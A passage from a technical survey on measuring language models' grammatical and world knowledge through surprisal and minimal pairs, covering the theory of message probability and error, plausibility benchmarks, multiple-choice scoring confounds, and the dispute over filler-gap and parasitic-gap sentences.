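Hu and colleagues consider their assumptions generally plausible and suggest that the exceptions could be informative. One exception they mention is a sentence with clauses nested three deep, where writers are more likely to make a mistake. The agreement error in "The key to the cabinets are on the table" is probably another exception. Where people often make a mistake, ε is larger and the gap is smaller, even for a model that has learned the rule perfectly. A difference in gap size between two constructions therefore partly reflects how often people make each mistake.

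A grammatical sentence can also get most of its probability from mistakes. "The dog chased its tale" is grammatical, but nearly everyone who writes it means "tail", so its probability is a poor measure of how often people want to describe a dog chasing a story.

The eight strings about the moon show what happens when R varies. The model of messages and errors can reproduce GPT-2's preference for "The moon emerge" over the grammatical "The moons emerge". Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the message about the one familiar moon has a surprisal of 20 bits, the message about some moon or other 24, and the message about several moons 30, and that each mistake adds 8 bits. Adding up the probabilities of all the ways to arrive at each string gives the following surprisals.

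| String | Grammatical? | Main source of its probability | Surprisal in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The moon emerges | Yes | The familiar moon, no mistake | 20.0 |
| A moon emerges | Yes | Some moon, no mistake | 23.9 |
| The moons emerge | Yes | Several moons, no mistake | 30.0 |
| The moon emerge | No | The familiar moon, one mistake | 28.0 |
| The moons emerges | No | The familiar moon, one mistake | 28.0 |
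| A moon emerge | No | Some moon, one mistake | 31.9 |
| A moons emerges | No | Some moon, one mistake | 31.9 |
| A moons emerge | No | Several moons, one mistake | 37.7 |

"The moon emerge" is one mistake away from both "The moon emerges" and "The moons emerge", but almost all of its probability comes from the first. It therefore differs from "The moons emerge" in message as well as in grammar.

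Hu and colleagues count this comparison among the seven minimal pairs in the eight strings. But their definition requires the ungrammatical member of a pair to be almost certainly a failed attempt at the grammatical member's message. "The moon emerge" cannot almost certainly be a failed attempt at two different messages, so strictly speaking only "The moon emerges" is its partner. Pairs like this can easily get into a benchmark because the two sentences still differ by only one word.

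### Three predictions

Hu and colleagues derive three predictions and test them on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. The English pairs come from BLiMP, SyntaxGym, the *Linguistic Inquiry* examples and SCaMP, which has separate sets of plausible and implausible sentences. The Chinese pairs come from two BLiMP-style benchmarks and a syntax textbook. They test one small model and one larger one for each language. The English models are GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and Llama 3 (70 billion).

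They first predicted that the log-probabilities of the two sentences in a pair would be positively correlated across pairs, because both contain the same log P(m*). If grammaticality alone determined probability, all ungrammatical strings would have about the same probability, close to zero. They found a strong positive correlation for every model and dataset. They also predicted a weaker correlation for pairs whose sentences differ more in meaning. They measured this difference with a separate model that turns each sentence into a list of numbers, with similar lists for sentences with similar meanings. The correlation generally fell as the distance between the two lists grew.

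These correlations are weak evidence for the theory, because almost any language model would produce them. Even a unigram model, which ignores grammar and context, gives similar log-probabilities to two sentences that share nearly all their words. Sentences that differ more in meaning usually share fewer words, so the weaker correlation is also expected.

The second prediction is that pairs with a larger surprisal gap should also have a larger difference in people's acceptability ratings. Hu and colleagues assume that a sentence's acceptability depends on how plausible its message is and how many errors it contains. The effect of the message cancels within a pair, as it does for log-probability, so both differences should depend mainly on the error. They tested this on 1,883 English pairs from *Linguistic Inquiry* and 213 Chinese pairs from the textbook, after removing the most loosely matched.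 The two differences were positively correlated in both languages. This is better evidence than the first result, because shared words cancel out of both differences and cannot produce the correlation.

The correlation should again weaken as the sentences in a pair diverge in meaning. It did in English, but Chinese showed no clear trend. Hu and colleagues suggest that the English pairs vary more in how closely they match, that Chinese speakers' ratings may reflect somewhat different things, or that the tool for measuring distance in meaning is worse for Chinese. The small number of Chinese pairs could also explain the lack of a trend. Hu and colleagues sorted the pairs into ten groups by distance, which leaves at most about 20 Chinese pairs in each group, too few for a stable correlation.

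The third prediction is that probability may separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly when the sentences do not come in pairs. For a grammatical sentence with message m₁ and an ungrammatical sentence with message m₂:

log P(grammatical) − log P(ungrammatical) ≈ log P(m₁) − log P(m₂) + log(K/ε)

A grammatical sentence has a higher probability than an ungrammatical one unless its message is so much rarer that the difference outweighs the effect of the error. How often this happens depends on how widely messages vary in probability. Suppose an error always adds 10 bits of surprisal, and the surprisal of messages follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 bits. A model would then rank every matched pair correctly, but its AUC, which compares sentences across pairs, would be only about 0.68. If the standard deviation were 5 bits, the AUC would be 0.92.

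Hu and colleagues pooled the sentences of each English dataset, including a further collection of 8,551 single sentences, and calculated the AUC for five scores: total log-probability, the average per token, SLOR, and two scores that compare the model's probability with that of a simpler process, such as choosing words at random. No score had an AUC above 0.75. The average and SLOR did best, so correcting for length helps somewhat. The same models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in about 80% of matched pairs.

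In this theory, probability should separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly even when a model has learned the grammar, whereas critics take poor separation as a sign that probability carries little information about grammar. The theory does not predict exactly how much overlap to expect, because nobody has measured how widely message probabilities vary. A model with an AUC of 0.75 could have good or poor grammatical knowledge.

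Hu and colleagues ask why language models almost always write grammatical sentences if they give so many ungrammatical ones a high probability. Their equation suggests that a model writing text in effect draws a message and then has a small chance of making an error, so ungrammatical strings as a group have little probability. But a single ungrammatical version of a common message can still be more probable than a grammatical sentence about something rare.

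### Judging a sentence by its neighbours

Comparing a sentence with others that express the same message can also help to judge a sentence that isn't part of a pair. *LM-Critic* (Yasunaga, Leskovec and Liang, 2021) used this idea to train a program to correct grammatical errors without human-labelled examples. The method makes many small random changes to a sentence and judges the original grammatical only if a language model gives it a higher probability than all the altered versions.

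Like the work of Lau and colleagues, "LM-Critic: Language Models for Unsupervised Grammatical Error Correction" avoids using a fixed probability cutoff to decide whether a sentence is grammatical. GPT-2, for example, gives the ungrammatical "Better that it" a higher probability than "Alice likes cats". On about 600 pairs of sentences and their corrections, taken from Wikipedia, a question-and-answer site and learners' essays, GPT-2 gave the correction the higher probability 94.7% of the time. Most of the exceptions were corrections that only added commas or quotation marks.

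Yasunaga and colleagues then tested the methods on the same sentences one at a time. They used F0.5, which combines precision and recall on a 100-point scale and gives more weight to precision. A fixed cutoff scored 54 for recognizing ungrammatical sentences and 56 for grammatical ones. Comparing each sentence with 100 altered versions scored 71 and 70, respectively.

The choice of changes made a large difference, as the table shows.

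| Changes to the sentence | Grammatical sentences accepted | Ungrammatical sentences caught |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors in single letters | 90.1% | 36.8% |
| Typing errors and changes to whole words | 10.2% | 95.5% |
| The same, without word changes likely to alter the meaning | 75.5% | 65.1% |

When the method altered sentences only with typing errors, it often failed to generate the correct version of an ungrammatical sentence, so it had nothing better to compare the sentence with. When it could change words without restriction, it rejected almost every grammatical sentence, because some altered version nearly always expressed something more probable. Deleting "not", for example, leaves a grammatical sentence with a different message. Even restricted word changes caused some false alarms. GPT-2 gave a higher probability to "they tour with such acts as Green Day" than to the original,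 which had "toured", though both are grammatical. These failures fit Hu and colleagues' theory, since each comes from comparing sentences with different messages.

### The same gap as evidence of world knowledge

The surprisal gap between two sentences reflects grammar when only the grammar differs, and it reflects which message is more probable when only the message differs. *Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) varied only the message to test what models know about everyday events. In most of its pairs, the two sentences contain the same words with the roles swapped, so they match in word frequency and length.

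The five models tested were BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2, GPT-J and MPT. The largest, MPT, has 30 billion parameters. A model was right if it gave the more plausible sentence the higher score, and people were right if their average rating for that sentence was higher.

| Contrast | Example | Pairs | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible or impossible | The teacher bought the laptop. / The laptop bought the teacher. | 128 | 93–98% | 100% |
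| Likely or unlikely, roles swapped | The nanny tutored the boy. / The boy tutored the nanny. | 129 | 74–84% | 95% |
| Likely or unlikely, one word changed | The actor won the award. / The actor won the battle. | 395 | 86–93% | 99% |
| Likely or unlikely, roles swapped, clearer cases | The cop is arresting the criminal. / The criminal is arresting the cop. | 38 | 79–89% | 100% |

People scored perfectly on the first contrast partly because Kauf and colleagues excluded participants who did not rate its plausible sentences clearly higher. But the models' difficulty with merely unlikely events does not depend on this exclusion, since it appears in all three of the other sets, including the one in which people had no trouble. Some of the models' errors come from debatable labels, such as the claim that an orderly is more likely to assist a dentist than the reverse. Others are clear mistakes,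 such as most of the models scoring "The trainee taught the craftsman" higher than "The craftsman taught the trainee".

As with grammar, the models did much worse when sentences were not compared in pairs. On a scale from 0 to 1, people rated possible events 0.78 higher than impossible ones on average, while the models' scores differed by only 0.19. Between likely and unlikely events, the difference was 0.38 for people and 0.06 for the models. The models' scores for the two sentences of a swapped pair were also correlated, at between 0.57 and 0.95. Kauf and colleagues attribute this correlation to the words the sentences share, which supports the suspicion that shared words could produce Hu and colleagues' first result.

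Log-probability also measures how likely people are to write something, which differs from how likely it is to happen. People seldom mention that a banana was yellow, because everyone expects it. Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024), in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, list this bias, word frequency and length among the factors that can distort the measure. They also compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of three seven-billion-parameter models. Instruction tuning usually changed accuracy by no more than a few percentage points, but Mistral's accuracy on swapped pairs such as the nanny and the boy fell from 82% to 73%.

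A harder test shows that high accuracy on such pairs can come from a shortcut. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, point out that the possible event in earlier tests was usually also the typical one, and that its words usually had an obvious connection with each other. They used sentences that separate these properties, such as "The cure for the disease was discovered by the …", which can end in five ways:

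- "Doctor" is typical.
- "Patient" is possible but unusual, and has a connection with cures and diseases.
- "Guest" is possible but unusual, and has no such connection.
- "Medication" is impossible but has a connection.
- "Stamp" is impossible and has no connection.

The table gives the percentage of 154 English pairs in which two base models gave the possible sentence the higher probability.

| Possible word | Impossible word | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
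|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | stamp | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| doctor | medication | 98.1% | 93.5% |
| patient | stamp | 97.4% | 97.4% |
| patient | medication | 79.4% | 72.9% |
| guest | stamp | 79.4% | 74.8% |
| guest | medication | 31.0% | 16.8% |

In the last row, where the impossible word fits the topic and the possible one does not, both models do far worse than guessing. Every other model that Michaelov and colleagues tested on English also scored below 50% on this comparison, and none scored above 50% on a Mandarin version. Among Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, neither size nor further training clearly improved accuracy here, although both helped on the other comparisons. The frequency of the two words also affected accuracy and may explain part of the failure, but fit with the topic still had an effect after Michaelov and colleagues accounted for frequency.

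A model can get such a pair wrong and still contain the information needed to get it right. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, looked for that information in the models' internal activations. They distinguish four kinds of event. For example, chilling a drink with ice is probable, with snow improbable, with fire impossible, and with "yesterday" inconceivable, because that phrase makes no sense.

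For each pair of these categories, they took matched sentences, subtracted the activations for one sentence from those for the other, and averaged the differences to get a direction in activation space that points from one category to the other. To classify a new pair of sentences, they checked which one lay further along that direction. In models with at least two billion parameters, this method matched or beat comparing sentence probabilities for every pair of categories they could test on new data. The advantage remained on the sentence pairs designed to mislead, some of which came from the same psychology experiment that Michaelov and colleagues used. In smaller models, the method was less reliable, and it was worse than probability at telling probable events from inconceivable ones.

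*Shades of Zero* (2025), a set of experiments on the same four categories, reports that people can tell impossible events from inconceivable ones, even though they rate both as having almost no chance of happening. For its tests of language models, the paper adds a fifth, ungrammatical kind of phrase, such as "chilling a drink using at". Grammatical errors and nonsense can both make a phrase very improbable, so a low probability alone does not show which is responsible.

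### Competition among ways of saying the same thing

Unlike these pairs, many tests of knowledge compare answers with completely different wording. A benchmark gives a question and several answers, and takes the answer with the highest probability as the model's choice. Katz (2026) notes in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* that this is a standard way to score multiple-choice tests. This scoring method introduces another confound, because a model divides the probability of an idea among all the ways of expressing it.

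Kauf and colleagues found that models' scores for descriptions of the same event depend heavily on wording. For pairs such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The instructor purchased the computer", people's ratings of the two versions correlated at 0.90, but the models' scores correlated at 0.27 to 0.56. Changing a sentence from active to passive mattered much less, with correlations of 0.79 or more.

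Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, give the example of a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water, with the options "coffee cup", "whirlpool bath", "cup" and "puddle". Only "whirlpool bath" makes sense, but most people would say "bathtub", which is not an option. The more probability a model gives to "bathtub", the less is left for "whirlpool bath", so "puddle" can end up with a higher probability even if the model favors the right kind of object. They also report that GPT-3 correctly ranks "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous country in North America, but ranks "Canada" higher if the correct option is written "U.S. of A."

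To correct for this, Holtzman and colleagues divide the probability of an answer after the question by its probability after a short neutral phrase:

score = log [ P(answer | question) / P(answer | neutral phrase) ]

For the bath question, the neutral phrase is "? the answer is:". Suppose, with made-up numbers, that "puddle" has a probability of 0.03 after the question and 0.003 after the neutral phrase, while "whirlpool bath" has 0.01 and 0.0001. After the question, "puddle" is three times as probable as "whirlpool bath". But relative to the neutral phrase, the question makes "puddle" only 10 times as probable and "whirlpool bath" 100 times, so the correction favours "whirlpool bath". SLOR uses a similar ratio, with each token's overall frequency in place of its probability after a neutral phrase.

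The table gives accuracy for the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, on some of the tests.

| Test | Total log-probability | Average per token | Corrected for wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 61.0% | 57.4% | 66.7% |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 85.2% | 82.8% | 89.2% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |
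| HellaSwag (what happens next) | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |

The correction improved results on most of the tests but worsened them on ARC Easy and HellaSwag. Changing the formula alone can therefore raise a model's measured knowledge of science by 25 points or lower it by 10.

Holtzman and colleagues also removed the competition between wordings in COPA, which asks, for example, whether a bar closed because it was crowded or because it was 3 a.m. They compared the probability of "The bar closed" after each cause, rather than the probabilities of the causes themselves. Because the scored text was the same in both cases, its wording could not favour either answer, and all the scoring methods did well. Minimal pairs limit the effect of wording in much the same way, by keeping it nearly constant. Hu and colleagues' theory treats wording as part of the message, so it cancels along with the content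 when the two sentences in a pair are compared.

Competition from unlisted strings can change which listed answer a model ranks first only if their total probability exceeds the gap between the top two answers. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives a check based on this. If the top two answers have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.25, and all unlisted strings share the remaining 0.20, then giving all of that 0.20 to the runner-up would raise it only to 0.45, so competition cannot have changed the choice. If the top two had 0.05 and 0.04, it could have. The paper also tested whether getting a model to put more probability on the listed answers makes it more accurate, and found that it does not always do so.

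Another way to reduce competition is to use answers that have few alternative wordings. Katz asks a model to rate something on a scale, such as 1 to 5, and measures the surprisal of each digit. The digit with the lowest surprisal is the model's rating, and the spread of probability over the other digits indicates how uncertain the rating is. Katz keeps the answer format constant and tries several versions of each question, but does not correct for any general bias a model may have toward particular digits.

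## Four-sentence designs and the dispute over filler-gap sentences

It is harder to match two sentences closely when a rule connects two places in a sentence than when it affects a single word, as with "is" and "are". In "I know what the cat chased", "what" stands for the thing the cat chased, but it comes at the start of the clause and leaves an empty place after "chased", where the object would normally go. Linguists call "what" the filler, the empty place the gap, and the connection between them a filler-gap dependency.

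A filler needs a gap, and a gap needs a filler. Combining the two choices gives four sentences, only two of them grammatical.

| | Gap | No gap |
|---|---|---|
| Filler | I know what the cat chased yesterday. (grammatical) | I know what the cat chased the mouse yesterday. (ungrammatical) |
| No filler | I know that the cat chased yesterday. (ungrammatical) | I know that the cat chased the mouse yesterday. (grammatical) |

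The design needs a verb that requires an object. "I know that the cat ate yesterday" is grammatical, so "ate" would not work.

### Subtracting one difference from another

The simplest test uses only the two sentences with "what". After "I know what the cat chased", a model gives some probability to "yesterday", which signals a gap, and some to "the mouse", which fills the empty place. The model passes this direct comparison if "yesterday" has the lower surprisal. But these are different words, so their frequencies affect the result, and a model might favour "yesterday" after "chased" whether or not the sentence contained "what". The sentences with "that" provide a baseline, as in this made-up case:

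| Beginning | Surprisal of "yesterday" | Surprisal of "the mouse" | Preference for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| I know what the cat chased … | 6 bits | 9 bits | 3 bits |
| I know that the cat chased … | 5 bits | 9 bits | 4 bits |

When the question word is present, the model's surprisal is 3 bits lower for the gapped version, so the model passes the direct comparison. But when the question word is absent and the gap is an error, surprisal is still lower for the gapped version, by 4 bits. The difference of differences is 3 − 4 = −1 bit, so the model fails that test, because the question word slightly reduced the gapped version's advantage.

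A model can also fail the direct comparison and pass the other test. Suppose it prefers "the mouse" to a gap by 8 bits after "what" and by 12 bits after "that". The question word then shifts the preference 4 bits towards the gap, but the model still prefers "the mouse".

With S for surprisal and the beginnings shortened to "what" and "that", the difference of differences is:

D = [S(the mouse | what) − S(yesterday | what)] − [S(the mouse | that) − S(yesterday | that)]

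Regrouping the same four numbers puts identical words inside each bracket:

D = [S(yesterday | that) − S(yesterday | what)] + [S(the mouse | what) − S(the mouse | that)]

The first bracket measures how much more surprising a gap is without a filler, and the second measures how much more surprising an object is after a filler. Howitt, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizations across filler-gap dependencies in neural language models*, call these the unlicensed gap effect and the filled gap effect. They should both be positive in a model that has learned the dependency. Since either effect alone can produce a large D, *Hierarchical Representation in Neural Language Models* (2019) reports them separately.

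The direct comparison therefore shows which continuation is more probable under the model after a question word. The two separate effects show whether the question word changes the surprisal of the same words in the right direction. D shows whether the question word makes the gap more probable relative to the alternative, regardless of which was more probable without it.

### What the subtraction assumes

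Subtraction removes a word's influence only if that influence adds the same number of bits after both beginnings. *Using Computational Models to Test Syntactic Learnability* (Wilcox, Futrell and Levy, 2021) explains when this holds, with an argument much like the one about "The old man the walls". The word "yesterday" can hardly follow "chased" without a gap, so its surprisal is the surprisal of a gap plus the surprisal of "yesterday" given a gap.

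If "yesterday" is equally likely after a gap in both cases, subtraction cancels the second part and leaves only the change in the probability of a gap:

S(yesterday | that) − S(yesterday | what) ≈ log₂ [P(gap | what) / P(gap | that)]

Suppose the probability of a gap is 1/2 after "what" and 1/64 after "that", and the probability of "yesterday" after a gap is 1/32. The surprisal of "yesterday" is then 6 bits after "what" and 11 bits after "that", a difference of 5 bits. A rarer word, with probability 1/1,024 after a gap, has surprisals of 11 and 16 bits, so the difference is still 5 bits.

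The filled gap effect is smaller in this example, at about 1 bit, because the probability of no gap is 1/2 after "what" and 63/64 after "that". A small effect is reasonable here because a filled place after "chased" is not yet an error. The sentence could continue "I know what the cat chased the mouse into", with the gap after "into". Adding the two effects gives a D of about 6 bits, which means the question word multiplies the odds of a gap by about 63.

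The assumption can fail when a gap after "that" is extremely improbable, because the critical word may then get most of its probability from continuations without a gap. "I know that the cat chased yesterday's mouse" also has the token "yesterday" directly after "chased". If this possibility alone gives "yesterday" a probability of 1/4,096 in the sentence with "that", its surprisal there cannot exceed 12 bits, and the unlicensed gap effect in the example cannot exceed 6 bits, however well the model has learned that gaps need fillers. D is therefore better for checking the direction of an effect than for ranking models that have all learned the rule.

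### Evidence that models learn the dependency and its limits

Wilcox and colleagues tested GPT-2, its much larger successor GPT-3, and two LSTMs, with a 5-gram model as a baseline. The smaller LSTM had learned from 90 million tokens of Wikipedia, which they estimate is about as much language as a child hears in eight years.

They first tested 63 sentences with gaps in three positions. Fillers and gaps had the expected combined effect on surprisal in all four neural models but not in the 5-gram model. The effect remained when more clauses came between filler and gap, as in "I know who the footman believed the countess offended at the ball", although it tended to weaken with distance. It shrank or reversed when the gap was in a part of the sentence where the grammar does not allow a link to the filler. A model that simply raised the probability of a gap everywhere after a question word would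 not show this reduction or reversal.

The hardest tests involved islands, which are parts of a sentence that a filler outside them cannot normally have its gap in. A clause beginning with "after" is an example:

- I know what the librarian misplaced. (grammatical)
- I know what the patron got mad after the librarian misplaced. (ungrammatical)

If a model has learned the restriction, the question word should have less effect on surprisal inside the island than outside it. Wilcox and colleagues tested four models on seven kinds of island each and found a statistically significant reduction in the effect in 24 of the 28 tests. GPT-3 and the larger LSTM passed all seven, and GPT-2 and the smaller LSTM passed five each. The estimated reductions ranged from 1.3 to 9.3 bits.

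A reduction could also mean that the models lose track of earlier words in any complicated sentence. To check this, Wilcox and colleagues used pronouns, which islands do not restrict. A model should still favour "her performance" over "his performance" following "The actress got mad after they insulted". The preference was as strong inside islands as outside them, so complexity alone does not explain the result.

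How much the effect must shrink is a matter of judgment. Howitt and colleagues distinguish a strict standard, which requires an effect of about zero inside an island, from a looser one, which requires only a reduction. A model whose D falls from 6 bits to 2 meets the looser standard but not the strict one. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained on 10 to 100 million words failed to learn two kinds of island in a study with stricter criteria. However, zero may be too strict a target where people's judgments vary. *Causal Drawbridges* (2026) notes that whether a joined verb phrase blocks the dependency depends on its content. For example, "I know what she hates art and loves" is bad, but "I know what she went out and bought" is fine.

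Yang and colleagues compare pairs of complete questions, such as "Who did he trust after seeing Jack?" and the ungrammatical "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" Both questions contain the same words, so the effect of word frequency cancels with only two sentences. But a model that gave a low probability to any sentence ending in "seeing" would also pass, and the design can't detect this because it has no versions without a question word.

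### Parasitic gaps

Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus*, argue that Wilcox and colleagues tested only the easier cases. (The argument in the title is that children learn more grammar than the language they hear could teach them, so some of it must be innate.) They tested sentences in which one gap makes another acceptable:

- I know who the story about upset. (grammatical)
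- I know who the story about upset Anna. (ungrammatical)

In the first sentence, a story about someone upset that same person, and there are gaps after "about" and "upset". The phrase "the story about" is the subject of its clause, and subjects are islands, so a gap inside it is normally ungrammatical, as the second sentence shows. Another gap outside the island makes it acceptable. Linguists call the gap inside the island parasitic because it depends on the other one.

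Lan and colleagues also tested across-the-board movement, in which both halves of a joined phrase have a gap, as in "I know who John met recently and is going to annoy soon". Filling only the second gap, as in "is going to annoy you soon", makes the sentence ungrammatical.

They used templates to generate 8,064 sets of four sentences for parasitic gaps and 6,624 for across-the-board movement, and tested seven models. The smallest was trained on 8.6 million tokens of speech involving children and the largest on about 400 billion tokens of text. The critical word for a gap was "soon" or "eventually" in the parasitic-gap sentences and "soon", "today" or "now" in the across-the-board ones. For a filled place it was "you", "us" or "Kim" in both types of sentence. Any preference for the right word, however small, counted as a success.

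GPT-3 did best on the direct comparison, scoring 40.9% for parasitic gaps and 71.6% for across-the-board movement. No other model exceeded 18.1% on the first or 30.1% on the second. Most models did better on the difference of differences, but only the two largest did convincingly well. GPT-2 got 68.8% of the parasitic-gap sets right.

Lan and colleagues then asked whether the smaller models failed because of their design or because their training text had too few examples. They retrained a transformer on Wikipedia text plus about 200 sentences with simpler structures than the test sentences. The table gives its accuracy before and after.

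| Test | Wikipedia only | With extra sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Parasitic gaps, direct comparison | 1.3% | 5.3% |
| Parasitic gaps, difference of differences | 14.4% | 65.5% |
| Across-the-board movement, direct comparison | 13.7% | 35.8% |
| Across-the-board movement, difference of differences | 56.7% | 97.2% |

They tentatively concluded that the model could learn the pattern, but that as much ordinary text as a child encounters does not contain enough evidence for it. The result comes from a single training run. Howitt and colleagues similarly retrained an LSTM with extra examples of one filler-gap construction and tested it on others. They concluded that the network relied on surface features of the input rather than on one generalization that covers all the constructions.

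A model that ignored "who" should score about 50% on the difference of differences. The original score was only 14.4%, which means that the question word usually shifted the balance away from the second gap. This may be because the first gap already satisfied the filler, so the model gave less probability to another.

### The same question with new sentences

Pistotti, Brown and Witbrock (2025), in *Evaluating The Impact of Stimulus Quality in Investigations of LLM Language Performance*, suspected that the sentences were partly to blame. One of Lan and colleagues' ungrammatical examples is "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy you soon." Lan and colleagues intended "John's talking" as a noun phrase, like "John's speech", but a model may read "John's" as "John is". On that reading, the sentence means roughly that the person John is talking to is going to annoy you, and it is awkward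 but not clearly ungrammatical.

Removing all such sentences helped GPT-2 only a little. Pistotti and colleagues then had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write new sentences with simpler subjects, such as "the story about", and checked them by hand. *Exploring Gaps in the APS* (2025), a second paper by Pistotti, Brown and Witbrock, used a larger set of the same kind. The table gives GPT-2's accuracy on all four sets.

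| Sentences | Sets | Direct comparison | Difference of differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lan and colleagues' original sentences | 8,064 | 5.6% | 68.8% |
| The same, without the "John's talking to" type | 5,760 | 7.0% | 72.9% |
| First new collection | 10 | 60.0% | 80.0% |
| Second new collection | 33 | 51.5% | 87.9% |

Ten sets are too few to show much, since 8 successes out of 10 are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 44% to 97%. The 33 sets are better evidence, because their 87.9% accuracy has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 72% to 97%, and the lower end is just above GPT-2's original score. But a language model also wrote these sentences, which may make them easier for other models.

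The large rise in the direct comparison mostly reflects word choice. In Lan and colleagues' sentences, "soon" and "eventually" had on average about 11.5 bits more surprisal than "you", "us" and "Kim". For one of their sentences, GPT-2 gave "you" 4.1 bits and "soon" 23.0 bits after a beginning with "who", and 5.8 and 23.3 bits after the version with "that". To overcome the average difference, a question word would have to change the relative surprisal by more than 11 bits, which is more than any of the island effects that Wilcox and colleagues measured. A low score on this comparison is therefore weak evidence that a model has not learned the dependency.

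Pistotti and colleagues prefer to measure how the question word affects surprisal at identical critical words. They made eight versions of each sentence, with "who" or "that" and with each of the two places empty or filled. In one set, the two versions with both places filled have "the story about the politician is likely to damage the campaign severely" after "who" or "that". The table gives the average change in GPT-2's surprisal when "who" replaces "that".

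| Place after "about" | Place after "damage" | Example of critical words | Change in surprisal with "who" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Empty | severely | −2.61 bits |
| Filled | Empty | severely | −3.50 bits |
| Empty | Filled | the campaign | +1.32 bits |
| Filled | Filled | the campaign | +4.22 bits |

The question word makes a gap in the second position less surprising to GPT-2 and a filled second position more surprising, whether or not the subject already contains a gap. All four effects are statistically significant, and Pistotti and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 has robust knowledge of how fillers and gaps go together, even in these sentences.

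The four signs do not quite show that GPT-2 has learned parasitic gaps, because a model that made gaps more probable everywhere after "who" would produce them too. The sizes of the effects are more informative. Adding the two effects for each kind of subject gives a D of 7.72 bits when the place after "about" is filled and 3.93 bits when it is empty. A speaker who knows the rule needs the second gap in both cases, since a gap inside the subject cannot satisfy the filler on its own. GPT-2's weaker effect when the place after "about" is empty suggests that it treats the first gap as partly satisfying the filler. However, the comparison sentence with "that" and an empty first place ("that the story about is likely to damage") is already ungrammatical before the critical word, which may distort the effect.

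### Why the verdicts differ

Pistotti and colleagues present the dispute largely as a choice between direct pairs and the difference of differences, D. But D is the sum of two direct-pair effects when the sentences differ only in the filler and the second gap. Wilcox and colleagues also based their statistical tests on the combined effect of all four sentences, and Lan and colleagues modelled their second criterion on that method. On the new sentences, both methods show that the question word moves GPT-2's predictions in the right direction. Measuring the two effects separately shows which half of the dependency a model has learned, but it does not overturn the result from D.

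Lan and colleagues' method differs in that their sentences with "that" also fill the first gap ("John's talking to Mary"). Because their baseline changes both the question word and the first gap, their subtraction cannot separate the two effects.

The studies also define success differently. Wilcox and colleagues test whether the average effect over a few dozen sentences is reliably different from zero, while Lan and colleagues count the sets in which the effect has the right sign. For example, a model whose effect averages 1.5 bits over 50 sets, with a standard deviation of 3 bits, would pass the first test because the average is more than three times its standard error. But if the effects are normally distributed, only about 69% of the sets would have the right sign.

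The most important difference is the models' training data. Lan and colleagues estimate that GPT-2's training text amounts to centuries of human experience, so its success is weak evidence that the amount of language a child receives is enough. *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, judges English parasitic gaps almost perfectly when asked about them, but this result has the same limitation. Lan and colleagues' stronger evidence is the failure of models trained on Wikipedia or on speech involving children. Pistotti and colleagues propose testing those models on their new sentences but did not test them, so flawed sentences could still account for part of that failure.

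## Comparing surprisal with human judgments and with the model's own answers

Researchers can ask a language model whether a sentence is acceptable, as linguists ask speakers, instead of measuring surprisal. The study of GPT-4 and parasitic gaps used this method. The two methods can give opposite results for the same model and nearly the same sentences. In 2023 and 2024, two groups of researchers argued in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* over which result to believe.

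### Eighty sentences, asked and scored

*Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy* (Dentella, Günther and Leivada, 2023) tested text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and the February 2023 version of ChatGPT, all from OpenAI, on 80 English sentences. The sentences covered eight constructions, with ten sentences for each, and half were grammatical. The study asked each model "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" ten times per sentence, which gave 800 answers per model. All three models are now historical, and their scores are weak evidence about current models.

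The table gives the published accuracy and share of "yes" answers. Because exactly half of the sentences were grammatical, these two figures determine the accuracy on each half, shown in the last two columns. Accuracy on grammatical sentences is the overall accuracy plus the share of "yes" answers minus 50 points. Accuracy on ungrammatical sentences is the overall accuracy plus 50 points minus the share of "yes" answers.

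| Model | Overall accuracy | "Yes" answers | Accuracy on grammatical sentences | Accuracy on ungrammatical sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 59.0% | 60.0% | 69.0% | 49.0% |
| text-davinci-003 | 55.6% | 89.1% | 94.7% | 16.5% |
| ChatGPT | 57.0% | 75.0% | 82.0% | 32.0% |

The models' answers were also unstable. Over ten repetitions of a sentence, an average of 1.84 answers differed from the model's more frequent answer (the maximum possible is five). Using only the more frequent answer for each sentence did not help, and it raised the share of "yes" answers from 74.7% to 85.0%.

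Eighty native speakers answered the same question, each for one construction. Their accuracy did not differ significantly from the models' on grammatical sentences but was far higher on ungrammatical ones. Their answers also became more stable with repetition. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models had not learned the relevant rules and could not serve as models of the human capacity for language.

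Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) objected in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* that asking a model whether a sentence is grammatically correct also tests whether it knows what "grammatically correct" means. For each sentence, they wrote a partner that differed only in the feature under test, and compared the probabilities of the two. The two older models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in all or nearly all pairs for every construction but one.

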